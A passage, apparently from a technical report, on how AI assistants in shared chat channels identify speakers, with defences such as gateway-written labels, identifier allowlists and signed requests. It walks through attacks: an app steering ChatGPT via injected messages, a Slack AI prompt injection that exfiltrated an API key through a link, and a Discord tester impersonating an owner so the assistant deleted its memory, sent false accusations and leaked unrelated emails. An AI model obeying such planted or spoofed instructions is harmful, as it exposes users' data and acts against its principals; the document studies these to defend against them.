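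In these tests, an attacker could lie about his permissions, but Yang and colleagues do not report a condition in which a message imitated another person's label. Ben can type the characters used in all three formats, and the formats may well differ in how well they withstand such imitation, so the tests do not show that any format will do.

Giving models more information about identity had mixed effects. In a follow-up with four models, the researchers added an authenticated list of everyone's identity, job and authority, and a procedure for resolving conflicts. Accuracy in carrying out instructions rose by 7.3 points for Qwen3-30B but fell by 5.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The changes for GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o-mini were within the margin of error.

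In another variant, the most junior job title had the highest authority, and the prompt explained that authority depended on who owned the task. Three of the four models performed as well as they did when titles and authority agreed, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 6.7 points. Some models apparently give weight to a senior title even when instructed otherwise. This matters for speaker labels because many people put their job title in their display name.

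#### The cost of tracking several people

Some of the difficulty comes from the number of speakers. Yang and colleagues also asked models to schedule meetings, first by talking to all the participants and then by talking to a single organizer who had the same calendars. With one organizer, success rose by 15 to 32 points across the four models tested.

The presence of other people affected access control differently across models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 protected information better when only the attacker was present, but GPT-5.2 leaked it in 32% of conversations alone with the attacker and in none when colleagues were also there. All four models served authorized people better when nobody else was speaking.

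In *MuPPET*, Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues (2026) found that models were more likely to leak private facts to a group than to a single colleague. They built 562 workplace conversations among teams of 20 and gave each model the whole message history in one user prompt. The assistant spoke for one employee, knew private facts about that person, and had to answer a colleague's question. A note specified who should not learn those facts. GPT-5.5 leaked them in 14% of cases when only the colleague would see the answer and in 27% when the group would. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 10% and 23%. Llama 3.1 8B was the only one of the seven models that leaked less in the group, and the difference was slight.

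To look for causes, the researchers asked the models simpler questions about 200 of these cases, beginning with who was taking part. When the two small Llama models leaked, they had usually failed this first question, but the frontier models seldom had. In most of their leaks, the frontier models either misjudged what the whole group should hear or answered all the simpler questions correctly. Clearer labels might therefore help small models keep track of the speakers, but stronger models often seem to identify the participants correctly and still reveal too much. The method shows which failures occur together but does not prove that one caused the other.

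### Connected apps that write into a conversation

Programs can be speakers too. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Apps in October 2025 to let outside programs work inside a ChatGPT conversation, and the catalogue grew from 122 apps that December to 888 by May 2026. All the apps a user connects share one conversation. An app can use a standard function to send the model its own message, such as a request to summarize the results the app has just returned.

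In *Confused ChatGPT*, Wang, Jha and Lin (2026) showed that one app can use this function to change how the model uses another. They wrote a sightseeing app and a hotel app and connected both to their own accounts. While the user was asking about Tokyo, the sightseeing app told the model that the trip was really to Osaka. When the user later asked for hotels, the model searched the hotel app for Osaka. In a second version, the model called the hotel app although the user had not asked for a hotel.

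Security researchers call this a confused deputy attack, in which a program with more authority acts for one with less. The sightseeing app could not operate the hotel app, but the model could. The wrong results would look to the user like a fault in the hotel app or an ordinary error by ChatGPT.

Both versions worked on all six ChatGPT models tested. Wang and colleagues ran several conversations per model but do not report how often the attack worked. They did not publish their apps, so they did not test whether the malicious one would pass OpenAI's review. Review has limits because an app can fetch the text of its messages from the developer's server after approval.

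According to the main results, five models received the app's message under the tool role and GPT 5.2 Thinking received it under the user role, where a first-person "correction" reads as if the user had changed her mind. The paper is inconsistent about GPT 5.5 Thinking, listing it with the tool role in the tables and the user role in the text. Two undocumented settings could also give the message the system role and hide it from the user. Wang and colleagues reported the problem to OpenAI in March 2026. OpenAI classified it as out of scope for its bounty program, and the settings still worked in May.

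The attack succeeded under the tool role. The tool label was accurate, but it did not identify the app, just as the user role does not identify the person. The payments channel has the same gap if an accounting program posts that Ana now wants a supplier paid into a new account. The model may later treat this as a fact about Ana's wishes, with nothing to show that it came from the program.

Wang and colleagues propose recording a source for every entry in the conversation and training models to respect it, since they think instructions alone would not be enough. They also propose separate partitions for each app's text and a permission system for anything passed between apps. They don't expect these measures to remove the risk entirely, because a model has to read an app's result to judge it, and the result can influence the judgment. As a first step, ChatGPT could show users every message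 that an app sends to the model, labeled with the app's name.

### What a good label needs

**The gateway should write the label and base it on the account identifier.** Two people may have the same display name, and the Discord test showed that an assistant can obey someone who has copied its owner's display name. The identifier alone means little to a model, so the gateway can look it up in its own directory and write a label such as "Ana, payments approver". The directory entry should state what the person may do, because a job title can mislead some models. This advice follows from how accounts work, and none of the studies in this section compared labels based on identifiers with labels based on display names.

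**The speaker label should stay outside the message body.** *GroupGPT* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a design for a group-chat assistant, represents each message as a text $u_i$ with a separate speaker identity $s_i$, so software can read the sender from a field instead of searching the text for a name. Yang and colleagues likewise recommend separate fields for identity, authority, provenance (where a text came from) and visibility (who may see it). With today's interfaces, the gateway still has to turn those fields into text before the model reads them, so the separation protects the gateway's records and checks more than the model. Giving each person their own role would preserve the separation in the model's input. That format would probably need new training, and experiments would have to show whether models still follow the roles when one person's message sounds like another's.

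**The gateway should escape look-alike labels in the body.** Let $E$ be a function that rewrites anything in a message that could pass for a label, in a way that software can reverse. The serialized conversation becomes:

$$S_E(M) = L(s_1)\,E(m_1)\,L(s_2)\,E(m_2) \cdots L(s_n)\,E(m_n)$$

Every label in this text is genuine, and a program could recover exactly who wrote each message. Ben's one long message no longer produces the same input as two short messages from Ben and Ana. But a model does not read labels as strictly as a program does, and it may accept a near match, such as a name with a similar letter from another alphabet or a sentence that sounds like Ana. Escaping did little to protect GPT-5.4 from the imitation role markers that Edelman and colleagues tested. How well it protects the names of individual speakers is still unknown. The gateway could make imitation harder by adding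 a random code to genuine labels and changing it with each request.

**A quotation's label needs to name both the person who posted it and the person quoted.** If Ben quotes Ana, the gateway has verified only that Ben posted the quotation. Labeling it "Ana" would present Ben's claim about what she said as her own statement. An accurate label is "Ben, quoting text he attributes to Ana". If the messaging service supplies the original message's ID, the gateway can fetch the message, confirm that Ana wrote those words and label the quotation as checked. If Ben pasted the text by hand, the gateway may have no original to fetch.

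**Summaries and memory should keep the speaker label.** The assistant that Shen and colleagues designed rewrites each message to remove personal information, then adds the result to the longer history that the main model reads. A name is personal information, so a step like this could turn "Ana approved the payment" into "a colleague approved the payment". If the speaker is recorded in a separate field, the gateway can copy that field unchanged. A summary that combines several messages needs to link to each one and note whether a person was speaking for herself or reporting someone else's decision. These recommendations for quotations, summaries and memory are based on reasoning, since neither Shen and colleagues nor the other researchers in this section measured how often labels survive such steps or how many errors keeping them would prevent.

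A label stored in the assistant's memory can record that Ana wrote something in March, but she may have changed jobs by June. The gateway therefore has to look up her current permissions whenever the assistant relies on an old message.

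## How an assistant comes to speak as someone else

People in a shared channel judge who wrote a message mainly from the name and picture beside it, so the bookkeeper may take an assistant's post for Ana's opinion. This can happen without an attacker. A developer may have connected the assistant through Ana's account because that was the easiest way into the channel, or the assistant may have summarized Ben's guess about Ana as a statement by her. An attacker can also exploit these weaknesses.

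### Posting through a person's account

An assistant that holds Ana's user token posts under her name. Slack now offers this access to outside assistants as a standard feature, through a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting models to tools. According to Slack, assistants such as Claude, Perplexity and Cursor can use the server to search a workspace, send or schedule messages with a person's token, and add emoji reactions on the person's behalf. A thumbs-up from Ana may therefore come from an assistant, which matters if her team treats it as consent.

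A sample app that Slack provides for the server can post in the #general channel "both as and on behalf of the user". When a message is posted as a manager, readers see only the manager's name, whereas a secretary who writes on behalf of the manager signs her own name and says who asked her to write.

Administrators can find out more than readers can, because every assistant that uses the server needs a registered app with a fixed identifier. Slack can therefore link each request to an app, and administrators can review the activity in audit logs. Slack's overview of the server doesn't say whether people in the channel see any mark on the message. The app's permissions don't show this either. Slack's *chat:write scope* explains that a single permission has replaced the separate ones for posting as a user and posting as a bot.

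A technical restriction in Microsoft Teams pushes developers toward user accounts. Outside software reaches Teams through an interface called Microsoft Graph, which lets a program send ordinary chat messages only when acting for a signed-in user. Microsoft describes this as the most important constraint on Entrabot, one of its agent projects.

The user doesn't have to be Ana, though. In *Sending Messages to a Microsoft Teams Channel from a Workflow*, a discussion among users of the automation tool n8n, one participant recommends asking IT for a separate "Bot" user, so that messages don't come from an employee's account. A developer can also build a Teams bot, which posts under its own name.

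An employee may not know that an agent is using her account. The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent* describes a flaw called AgentForger. One click on a manipulated link created a ChatGPT agent that acted under the employee's identity, with her existing app permissions and no approval prompts. In tests by the security company Zenity Labs, the agent sent messages to colleagues from the employee's Teams account. Zenity reported the flaw on June 4, 2026, and OpenAI fixed it four days later by removing the part of the link that carried the instructions.

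### Program accounts with changeable names

A program with its own account can still look like Ana if it can choose the name and picture beside each message. Slack lets an app supply both along with the text if it has an additional permission, which Slack's *chat:write.customize scope* describes as sending messages with "a customized username and avatar".

Slack's *chat.postMessage method* sets conditions for using this feature to post as a person. The person must have given permission, the app must be responding to something the person did, and the developer must have made clear in advance that the app will post in this way. The only technical barrier is the app's own permission, so Slack relies on the developer's honesty and care to ensure that Ana agreed to a particular message. Mistakes are also hard to undo, because an app can't use Slack's delete function on a message it sent while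 impersonating another user.

The feature has legitimate uses. OpenClaw uses it to post under the active agent's name and icon, so people can tell apart several agents that share one Slack app. But the same feature can also make a program harder to recognize.

Slack has restricted renaming before. Some users were posting messages with tokens they had found in the code of Slack's own software. Slack's *Authorship changing for older tokens* (2016) announced that messages sent with these outdated tokens could no longer carry an altered name or picture.

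Discord offers a similar feature through webhooks, which are web addresses that a program can use to post in a channel. Creating a webhook requires a permission, but according to Discord's *Webhook Resource*, posting through one requires neither a bot account nor a login. Anyone who obtains the secret address can post, and each message can have its own name and picture. Discord doesn't allow "discord" or "clyde", the name of its own bot, in a webhook's default name, but a webhook can still use a person's name, such as "Ana".

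Slack and Discord normally show a small "APP" tag beside a program's name, which would give the bookkeeper a clue that a program, not Ana, posted the message. Neither service's rules on renaming cover the tag, so a company should check that it appears on the phones and computers its staff use.

Teams has a narrower feature. A bot can send a card (a formatted message that may include buttons) with a header that names both a person and the bot, as in Microsoft's example "Megan Bowen via Poll". The header appears only if the developer's code adds it. In the n8n discussion, a user who had set the author's name and picture for Slack messages found no equivalent in n8n's connection to Teams.

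| Method | Name that readers see | Other record of the program |
|---|---|---|
| Slack, user token | The person's | App identifier and audit logs, for assistants that use the MCP server |
| Slack, bot token with the renaming permission | Any name the app supplies | Bot identifier |
| Discord webhook | Any name supplied with the message, within Discord's naming rules | The webhook's own identifier |
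| Teams, acting for a signed-in user | The user's | An app identifier, if a Teams app made the message |
| Teams bot card with attribution | The person's and the bot's | The bot's name in the header |

Software can often detect that a program wrote a message when readers can't. When a bot posts in Slack under another name, the message still carries the bot's identifier, and Microsoft notes that the record of a message created by a Teams app includes the app's identifier. A gateway that reads these fields would detect that a program wrote the message headed "Ana", but the bookkeeper sees only what is on the screen.

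### Words attributed to a person

An assistant can post under its own name and still misrepresent someone. Suppose Ben writes, "Ana should be fine with this one." The assistant later summarizes the thread as "Ana is fine with the invoice." The bookkeeper can see that a program wrote the summary, but she may still believe it reports something Ana said.

Quotation marks can make the error more convincing. A model composes a quotation the same way it composes the rest of its answer, so the words may differ from the original or be invented. Here too, the gateway can fetch the original and insert the exact words, so that the model only chooses which message to quote. This prevents invented quotations, though the model could still choose a misleading one.

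Names inside messages cause a related problem. When someone mentions a colleague in Teams, the bot receives the colleague's unique identifier along with her name in the text. Microsoft warns developers not to rely on the text for information about the user. The bot can tell from the identifier which colleague Ben mentioned, but it can't tell from the mention whether she replied or what she said.

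### An outsider's text in the assistant's voice

The assistant can also pass on an attacker's words as its own answer. In August 2024, the security company PromptArmor showed how this could happen with Slack AI, which answered questions by searching messages in the user's private channels and in every public channel in the workspace, including those the user had never joined.

PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes two demonstrations. In the first, a user had stored an API key, which works like a password for software, in a private channel. The attacker had an account in the same workspace but couldn't see that channel. They created a public channel with no other members and posted an instruction there.

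When the user asked Slack AI for the key, the search found both messages and placed them in the same context. The model followed the attacker's instruction and answered with what looked like an error message and a link to log in again. The link's URL contained the key, so clicking it would have sent the key to the attacker.

The answer came from a trusted feature and cited only the user's private channel, which no one else could read. The attacker's message also didn't appear on the first page of search results, so the user had little chance of discovering where the text came from.

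In the second demonstration, a user asked about messages from a named colleague, and Slack AI answered with a link that the attacker had written. The user could easily have thought the colleague had shared it. This time the answer cited the attacker's channel. PromptArmor concluded that the choice of citations was fairly random.

#### Slack's response

PromptArmor reported the problem on August 14, 2024, and Slack replied five days later that the evidence was insufficient. Slack said the information in the first video came from a public channel, which every member of a workspace can search by design. The attacker's message was in a public channel, but by PromptArmor's account the key was in a private one. Letting members read a public message is different from letting that message control what the assistant does with private messages. Willison (2024), in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via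 indirect prompt injection*, took the reply as a sign that Slack did not yet understand the nature or severity of the problem.

PromptArmor published its findings on August 20, and Slack released a patch the same day. In a statement on August 21, Slack (2024) said that the attack required an account in the same workspace and "very limited and specific circumstances". The company said it had no evidence of unauthorized access to customer data. It didn't explain in the statement whether the patch corrected the citations, blocked the links or changed something else.

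The demonstrations show that the attack was possible, and Slack's patch supports that conclusion. They don't show how often it would have worked, because PromptArmor gave two examples and no success rate. PromptArmor also sells a service that monitors AI products for such flaws. After the tests, on August 14, Slack AI began to search uploaded documents, and PromptArmor predicted that text hidden in a document would have the same effect. If so, an outsider without a Slack account could have carried out the attack by getting an employee to upload such a document.

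#### What has changed since

Slackbot, the account that used to deliver Slack's official notices about matters such as channel membership and data retention, is now where people talk to Slack's AI. Slack (2026) announced in June that these notices would come from a separate system account called "Slack", and that old notices would move there too. The AI's answers and the company's notices therefore no longer appear under the same name.

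According to Slack, when an app addresses a message to a person's user identifier, the message appears in that person's conversation with the "Slack" system account. The developer has to use a different identifier to reach the conversation with the app itself. An app's message can therefore appear in the same conversation as official notices, and a reader who looks only at the conversation's heading may trust it too much.

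Slack now also encourages developers to have agents cite their sources, so that people can check the answers. The answer in the first PromptArmor demonstration did have a citation, which shows why the choice of sources matters.

### Labels for readers

A separate account for the assistant prevents the bookkeeper's mistake only if the account has a recognizable name and the operator doesn't let the model change that name. When a message needs to come from Ana, the assistant can draft it for her to read and send. Slack's MCP server includes a tool for this. A separate account would not have helped in the Slack AI case, because the users knew they were talking to an assistant.

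The gateway or the messaging service should add the badge that marks a message as AI-written. If the operator only instructs the model to say in each message that it is an AI, planted text can make it stop. In Teams, the developer's code can attach an "AI-generated" label after the model has written its answer, as Microsoft's sample code does. The model cannot remove that label, although the developer can leave it out.

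Such labels don't always appear where they should. In mid-2024, when the Teams label was in preview, Microsoft's *Bot messages with AI-generated content* noted that it worked in one-to-one and group chats but not in channels, and only in the web and desktop versions. In January 2026, mj2148 (2026) reported in *AI content label is not appearing when using Microsoft botbuilder Typescript library* that copying Microsoft's sample code exactly produced no label. This is a single report, and the cause may lie in the developer's set-up, but it shows why an operator should check the finished message as well as the code.

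The messaging service can also apply a label without the developer's help. Microsoft's *MC1251206* (2026) describes a feature that detects outside bots when they join a Teams meeting, labels them and lets the organizer admit or remove them. The rollout began in May 2026, with completion planned for October. A bot can't opt out, but it could go unlabeled if Teams failed to detect it. The feature doesn't label posts in channels.

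Even a reliable "AI-generated" badge shows only that a program wrote the message. The same badge would appear on an accurate summary of Ana's decision and on a link planted by an attacker.

A line such as "posted by the assistant for Ana" shows both the assistant and the person whose request led to the message. Slack advises developers to log who triggered each request, so the gateway can write the line from its own record. If Ben asks the assistant to post what Ana thinks, the line should read "for Ben".

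The label should include only what the gateway can confirm. "Posted for Ana" could mean that she asked for a message on the subject, or that she read this exact text and agreed to it. A clearer label would be "written by the assistant at Ana's request, not reviewed by her". If she has reviewed the text, the label can include that, but reviewing a message about a payment doesn't mean she approved the payment.

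This line can also disappear on some devices. In 2022, jocsch reported in *Mention + onBehalf is not working in IOS mobile client* that the Teams header naming the person and the bot was missing on an iPhone or iPad whenever the card mentioned someone. The same card displayed correctly on a computer.

A Slack message can have formatted blocks and a plain text field, and the gateway should put the label in both. Slack says that notifications show the plain text and that screen readers normally read only that field. If the label is only in a block, a blind colleague won't hear it, and someone who reads the notification on a locked phone won't see it.

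**Links to sources** are the most useful of these labels when a summary misstates what Ana said, because the bookkeeper can open the linked message and see that Ben wrote it. Links can also expose an outsider's text, but only if the answer cites every message that contributed to it, as PromptArmor's standard requires.

A model may not accurately report which messages influenced its answer, and planted text could include an instruction to leave one out. But the gateway puts the messages into the model's context, so it can list all of them, or at least mark any that came from a channel the user hasn't joined. A full list may be too long to read, so the gateway could show the model's chosen sources first and keep the rest one click away. Limiting what the assistant searches would shorten the list and reduce the risk.

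The gateway also has to check that the links appear. Microsoft warns that a citation in Teams is visible only if the message text contains the matching number in brackets, so when the model writes the text, a source will not appear if the model omits its number. The gateway can compare the numbers in the text with the list of sources before it posts, and add any that are missing.

None of these labels helps a reader who doesn't notice or understand them. Slack's *App design* tells developers that some people "may not even know that Slack apps exist" and may take an app for part of Slack. An "APP" tag beside Ana's name might mean nothing to such a reader, or might suggest that she was using a phone app.

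To test how well the labels work, researchers could show bookkeepers the same message under different labels, among the dozens of others they read in a day, and then ask who wrote it, who requested it and whether they would pay the invoice. The last answer matters most, because a bookkeeper may correctly say that the assistant wrote the message and still treat it as Ana's decision.

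## How senders are checked: names, account identifiers and signed requests

A copied display name can deceive an AI assistant as well as a person. *Agents of Chaos* describes how twenty AI researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 trying to make assistants misbehave on private Discord servers. The assistants ran on OpenClaw, and each had a virtual machine, an email account, memory files and the ability to run commands. Each also had an owner, who had set it up and had authority over it, and everyone else was a non-owner.

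The researchers deliberately put no limits on the assistants' tools and let them rewrite their own instructions. They also let non-owners message the assistants directly, although OpenClaw's security advice is to keep untrusted people out of such channels. The researchers wanted to find out which failures were possible and did not estimate how often they happen.

### A copied name in two channels

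One tester repeatedly asked an assistant called Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and said that such requests should go to its owner, Chris. The tester then changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed that the account identifier had not changed and refused again.

The tester then opened a new private channel with Ash under the same false name. This time Ash accepted the tester as its owner. It complied with a request to shut down the system and deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and character. The tester was also able to change Ash's name and reassign administrative access.

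The tester used the same account in both channels, but Ash could see different things in each. The first channel's history showed the account's identifier under another name, next to requests Ash had already refused, so the new name didn't match the record. The private channel had no history, so even if Ash saw the identifier there, it had no earlier messages to check it against. According to the researchers, Ash relied mainly on the display name and the tone of the conversation in that channel.

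The researchers suggest putting both the owner's name and permanent Discord identifier in the assistant's standing instructions. OpenClaw loads these instructions every time the model runs, so Ash could have compared the sender's identifier with the owner's in a new channel too. The researchers call this a partial remedy. It works within Discord, but an assistant that also reads email and other services may not find an equally stable identifier in each.

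The remedy also relies on the model to compare the identifiers and keep the stored one safe, but Ash could edit its own instructions. Another incident in the study shows that a model can misread an identifier. An assistant called Flux saw its own earlier messages tagged with its user identifier and concluded that a second copy of itself was writing them. It began posting its source code in the channel to compare itself with the supposed copy, and took about six minutes to sort out the confusion. A gateway can compare two identifiers with one line of ordinary code before the model reads anything, so the content of a message cannot change the result.

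*Agents of Chaos* notes that several researchers tried and failed to pass for an owner before one of them found the private-channel route. After the two weeks ended, another researcher used the same method to pose as Chris and tell Ash that a man with an invented name was threatening him. Ash emailed the accusation to its entire contact list, and within minutes recipients were asking about it. The message came from Ash's real account, so they had no reason to doubt it.

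### Strangers under their own names

In other tests, non-owners made requests without pretending to be the owner. These people, some from outside the laboratory, asked the assistants to run commands, move files and look things up. The assistants complied with most requests that did not look harmful. One researcher told the assistant Ash that an email had gone missing and that time was short. Ash responded with a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with the researcher, and later supplied the full text of nine unrelated ones.

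The wording of a request could matter more than who made it. An assistant called Jarvis refused to give someone other than its owner the Social Security number in an email, but when asked for the whole email, it disclosed the number along with bank and medical details.

A perfect identity check would not have prevented any of this, because the assistants had no enforced rule about who could read the owner's mail. Security engineers distinguish authentication, which establishes who someone is, from authorization, which establishes what that person may do. In the payments channel, even after the gateway verifies that Ben wrote a message, it still has to look up whether Ben can approve a transfer.

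### Allowlists that matched names

An allowlist combines identifying a sender with granting access. If the software matches the wrong person to an entry, that person immediately gets the access that goes with it. In 2026, public databases of software faults repeatedly recorded this problem in OpenClaw, whose `allowFrom` setting lists the people who may use the assistant.

| Service | What OpenClaw could match | First public record | Severity out of 10 | Affected versions |
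|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telegram | Username | 18 February 2026 | Medium, 5.9 (older scale) or 6.9 (newer) | Up to 2026.2.13 |
| Discord | A simplified form of the name | 3 March 2026 | Medium, 6.5 (older scale) | Before 2026.2.22 |
| Slack | Display name | 12 June 2026 | High, 8.6 (newer scale) | Before 2026.5.3 |
| Discord | Display name | 16 June 2026 | High, 8.1 (older scale) or 8.6 (newer) | Before 2026.5.7 |

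On Telegram, a username can pass from one person to another. If Ana gave up her username and someone else took it, the allowlist would admit the new holder. According to OSV's *OpenClaw Telegram allowlist authorization accepted mutable usernames* (2026), the corrected version rejects usernames and accepts only senders' numeric identifiers. It also warns operators about old username entries, and a repair command tries to convert them. The command can only find a username's current holder, so if the username has already changed hands, the new holder would get a permanent entry. An operator should therefore confirm each number with the person it is meant for.

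Slack and Discord display names are easier to exploit because the attacker doesn't have to wait for a name to become free. OSV's *OpenClaw* (2026) explains that a Slack user who could change their display name could match an allowFrom entry meant for someone else. OSV's *Privilege Escalation via Mutable Slack Display Names in allowFrom* (2026) had disclosed the fault three weeks earlier. VulnCheck's *Privilege Escalation via Mutable Discord Display Names in allowFrom* describes the same fault for Discord, and *CVE-2026-53849* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, gives the date and both scores.

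Since the Slack correction, OpenClaw accepts only permanent Slack user identifiers unless the operator turns on `dangerouslyAllowNameMatching`, according to SecureLayer7's *OpenClaw Slack allowFrom Authentication Bypass via Mutable Display Names*. Operators who upgrade still have to replace the names in the old list with these identifiers. They also need to check the exact version number, because OSV gives 2026.5.3 as the first stable corrected version but lists 2026.5.3-1 as affected.

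On the newer scale, the Slack fault scored higher than the Telegram fault because the assessors assumed it would do more damage to private information and to the system. They rated both as easy to exploit. The actual damage depends on how the operator has set up the assistant. A stranger who reaches an assistant that only answers questions about office hours gains little, but one who reaches the payments assistant could ask it for a transfer.

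OpenClaw's February fix for Telegram evidently did not cover its other connections. GitLab's *OpenClaw* (2026) describes the same fault in the allowlist for Matrix, an open messaging network, and OSV's *CVE-2026-53857* describes it for the messaging app Zalo. An operator who runs one assistant on several services therefore has to check each service's allowlist.

#### How two names become one

An impersonator could exploit the March fault without copying a name exactly. According to GitLab's *OpenClaw has a Discord `allowFrom` slug-collision authorization bypass* (2026), the software reduced Discord names to slugs before comparing them. A slug is a simplified version of a text, typically in lower case with hyphens in place of spaces and punctuation, so different names could produce the same slug.

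If $f$ is the function that makes the slug, the software admits a sender with the name $n$ whenever

$$f(n) = f(e)$$

for some name $e$ on the allowlist. The function throws away differences in spelling, so two different names can produce the same result. With a typical slug function, "Ana Ruiz" and "ana_ruiz" both become "ana-ruiz". Someone who could not take Ana's exact name could take a similar one, and two honest people could also collide by accident. The simplification presumably spared operators from mistakes over capital letters and spaces, but it also made the list less strict than it looked.

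Account identifiers avoid the problem if the software compares the complete code, character by character. The operator should store the service and workspace with each identifier, because "U123" on one service is unrelated to "U123" on another. For Ana, the company's directory might hold one entry for Slack and another for Telegram, both linked to her staff record so that an administrator can withdraw every entry when she leaves. Her name can stay in the directory for people to read, but the software should not use it in the decision.

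### Slack's signed requests

An allowlist of identifiers is useful only if the identifier in the event is genuine. A gateway that receives Slack events over the web has an address that outsiders can also reach. Anyone who finds the address could send a fake event with Ana's identifier in the sender field, and it would pass the allowlist.

Message authentication closes this gap. It is a cryptographic check that a message came from the holder of a certain key and that nobody has altered it. Slack gives each app a signing secret, a string that only Slack and the app's operator should know. For every request it sends, Slack computes a tag:

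$$\text{tag} = \text{HMAC-SHA256}(\text{secret},\ \text{version}:\text{timestamp}:\text{body})$$

The version is currently "v0", the timestamp is the time of sending in seconds, and the body is the content of the request, including the sender's identifier and the text. Colons separate the three parts. SHA-256 is a hash function, which turns text of any length into a fixed-length code. Changing a single character of the text produces an entirely different code. HMAC is a standard way of mixing a secret into the calculation, so that someone without the secret cannot work out the right tag. Slack sends the tag and the timestamp in the request's headers, which are lines of information before the body.

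The gateway repeats the calculation with its own copy of the secret. It accepts the request only if both of these conditions hold:

$$|\,t_{\text{now}} - t_{\text{sent}}\,| \le 300 \text{ seconds} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{tag}_{\text{computed}} = \text{tag}_{\text{received}}$$

The gateway has to use the body exactly as it arrived. If it converts the body into a data structure and writes it out again, the spacing or the order of the fields may change, and the tag of a genuine request will then no longer match. Slack also advises developers to compare the tags with a function designed for this. An ordinary comparison may stop at the first wrong character, so an attacker who measures the response time precisely could learn how much of a guess was right. Several of Slack's programming libraries perform the whole check automatically.

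#### One request for 400 euros

Suppose Ben posts "Please pay the 400 euros" and Slack sends the event at 10:00:00. The body contains Ben's identifier, and the tag matches the body. An attacker later gets a copy of the complete request, for example from a carelessly stored log, but not the secret.

| What the gateway receives | Time of arrival | Does the tag match? | Is the timestamp recent? | Result |
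|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original request | 10:00:01 | Yes | Yes | Accepted |
| A copy with 4,000 euros in place of 400 | 10:01:00 | No | Yes | Rejected |
| A copy with Ana's identifier in place of Ben's | 10:01:00 | No | Yes | Rejected |
| An exact copy | 10:20:00 | Yes | No | Rejected |
| A copy with a new timestamp | 10:20:00 | No | Yes | Rejected |
| An exact copy | 10:02:00 | Yes | Yes | Accepted, unless the gateway remembers the original |

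The attacker cannot change the amount or the sender, because either change would require a new tag. The tag is also calculated from the timestamp, so the attacker cannot make an old request look recent.

The last row shows a replay that arrives within the five minutes. To stop it, the gateway can keep the tags of the requests it has accepted and ignore any request that repeats one. It should keep each tag for ten minutes, because a request whose timestamp is five minutes ahead of the gateway's clock will pass the time check for that long. If Ben himself posts the same sentence again, Slack sends a new event with a new timestamp and a new tag, and the gateway correctly accepts it as a second message. The tag does not establish whether that message approves a second payment of 400 euros.

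#### Keeping the secret

Slack and the operator share a secret, so anyone who steals it from the operator can create events that look as though Slack sent them. An assistant like Ash, with free access to the files on its machine, could reveal the secret to someone who asked in the right way. The operator should keep the secret where the assistant cannot read it. If it leaks, the operator can have Slack generate a new one.

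Slack also offers a check called mutual TLS, in which Slack's server presents a certificate when it connects. A company's outer server usually examines the certificate, then passes the certificate's domain to the application behind it in a header. Slack warns developers to make sure that incoming requests don't already contain that header. Otherwise an outsider could write Slack's domain in it, much as Ben could type Ana's speaker label into a message.

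### Discord's public-key signatures

Discord uses a pair of keys instead of a shared secret. It signs each request with a private key that it keeps to itself, and the app checks the signature with the matching public key. As Discord's *Interactions Overview* describes, the method is Ed25519, a widely used signature scheme, and the check covers the timestamp followed directly by the body:

$$\text{Verify}(\text{public key},\ \text{timestamp} \,\|\, \text{body},\ \text{signature})$$

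The symbol $\|$ means that the software joins the two texts. A public key can check signatures but cannot create them, so someone who copies all the gateway's settings still cannot forge a request from Discord. In the 400-euro example, changing the amount or the sender would invalidate the signature, as it does on Slack.

A late copy of a signed request might be accepted on Discord. The signature protects the timestamp from changes, but Discord's sample code in JavaScript, Python and Java does not check how old the timestamp is. An app that uses this code would accept an exact copy of a 10:00 request at 10:20, or the following week. Adding a time limit and a record of earlier requests, as on Slack, would solve this.

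Discord tests whether apps check request signatures. It routinely sends requests with false signatures, which an app must answer with an error. If the app accepts one, Discord removes the app's address from its settings and notifies the developer. A gateway without this check should not stay in service for long.

An app gets these signatures on interactions, such as commands and button presses, only if it has chosen to receive the interactions as web requests. By default, Discord delivers them over a lasting connection called the Gateway (distinct from the assistant's gateway). The app opens this connection to Discord itself, so outsiders have no address to which they could send a false event. The app relies on the connection's security and has no separate signature to check for each event.

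### What a valid check proves

When Ben's request passes the signature check, it establishes that Slack sent this event to this app within the last few minutes, that the event contains Ben's account identifier, and that nobody changed it on the way. The gateway can then safely check the identifier against an allowlist. It can do the same for a command that approves a payment, because the signature establishes which account issued the command.

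A signed request can still contain an untrustworthy name. Slack's sample request includes a user identifier and a user name, and the signature covers both. If Ben chose the name himself, a valid signature shows only that Slack passed it on. A gateway could verify the signature correctly and then check the name instead of the identifier, which would give it the same fault as OpenClaw's allowlists.

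The signature does not authenticate quoted text either. If Ben writes "Ana has agreed to this", the signature is valid whether she agreed, refused or never heard of the payment. Likewise, a signed notice that Ben uploaded an invoice does not show who wrote the invoice.

The gateway can also lose the sender's verified identifier if it keeps only the message text, so it has to store the two together and check the identifier again before any tool runs.

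#### Account takeover

All of these checks apply to the account rather than the person using it, so Ben would pass them if he used Ana's unlocked laptop, as would a thief with her password or a program with her user token. In *Phishing the agent*, a report by the identity company Okta, Kirk and Daly (2026) tested an assistant assuming an attacker had taken over its user's Telegram account. They concluded that whoever controls the channel can control the assistant and everything it has permission to access.

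The gateway cannot detect a stolen account from the event, because the event may be identical to one Ana would have caused herself. Ash could notice a contradiction when the false Chris appeared in the old channel, but a thief using Ana's account has her name, identifier and message history. A model might treat an unusual request or unfamiliar tone as suspicious, but the thief can read Ana's old messages and imitate them.

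Protection has to come from outside the message. A second factor at sign-in, such as a code from Ana's phone, makes a stolen password less useful, but it doesn't protect a laptop where she is already signed in. For a payment, the company can ask for confirmation on another device or a signature made with a key that the messaging service does not hold. It can also limit how much any single account can make the assistant do.

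Once Ana discovers the theft, acting quickly matters more than proving who wrote each message. An administrator can remove her identifiers from the allowlist, sign her account out everywhere and cancel its tokens. The gateway should also hold any unsent payments the account requested until Ana confirms them by another route.

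## How approvals are forged

An attacker can forge Ana's approval without stealing her account if the assistant accepts something else as her approval. The simplest method is a claimed approval, which is text that reports consent nobody gave. For example, Ben might write that Ana agreed this morning, or a supplier might say so in an invoice. Ben's message arrives under his own name with a valid signature, so it passes every check on the sender.

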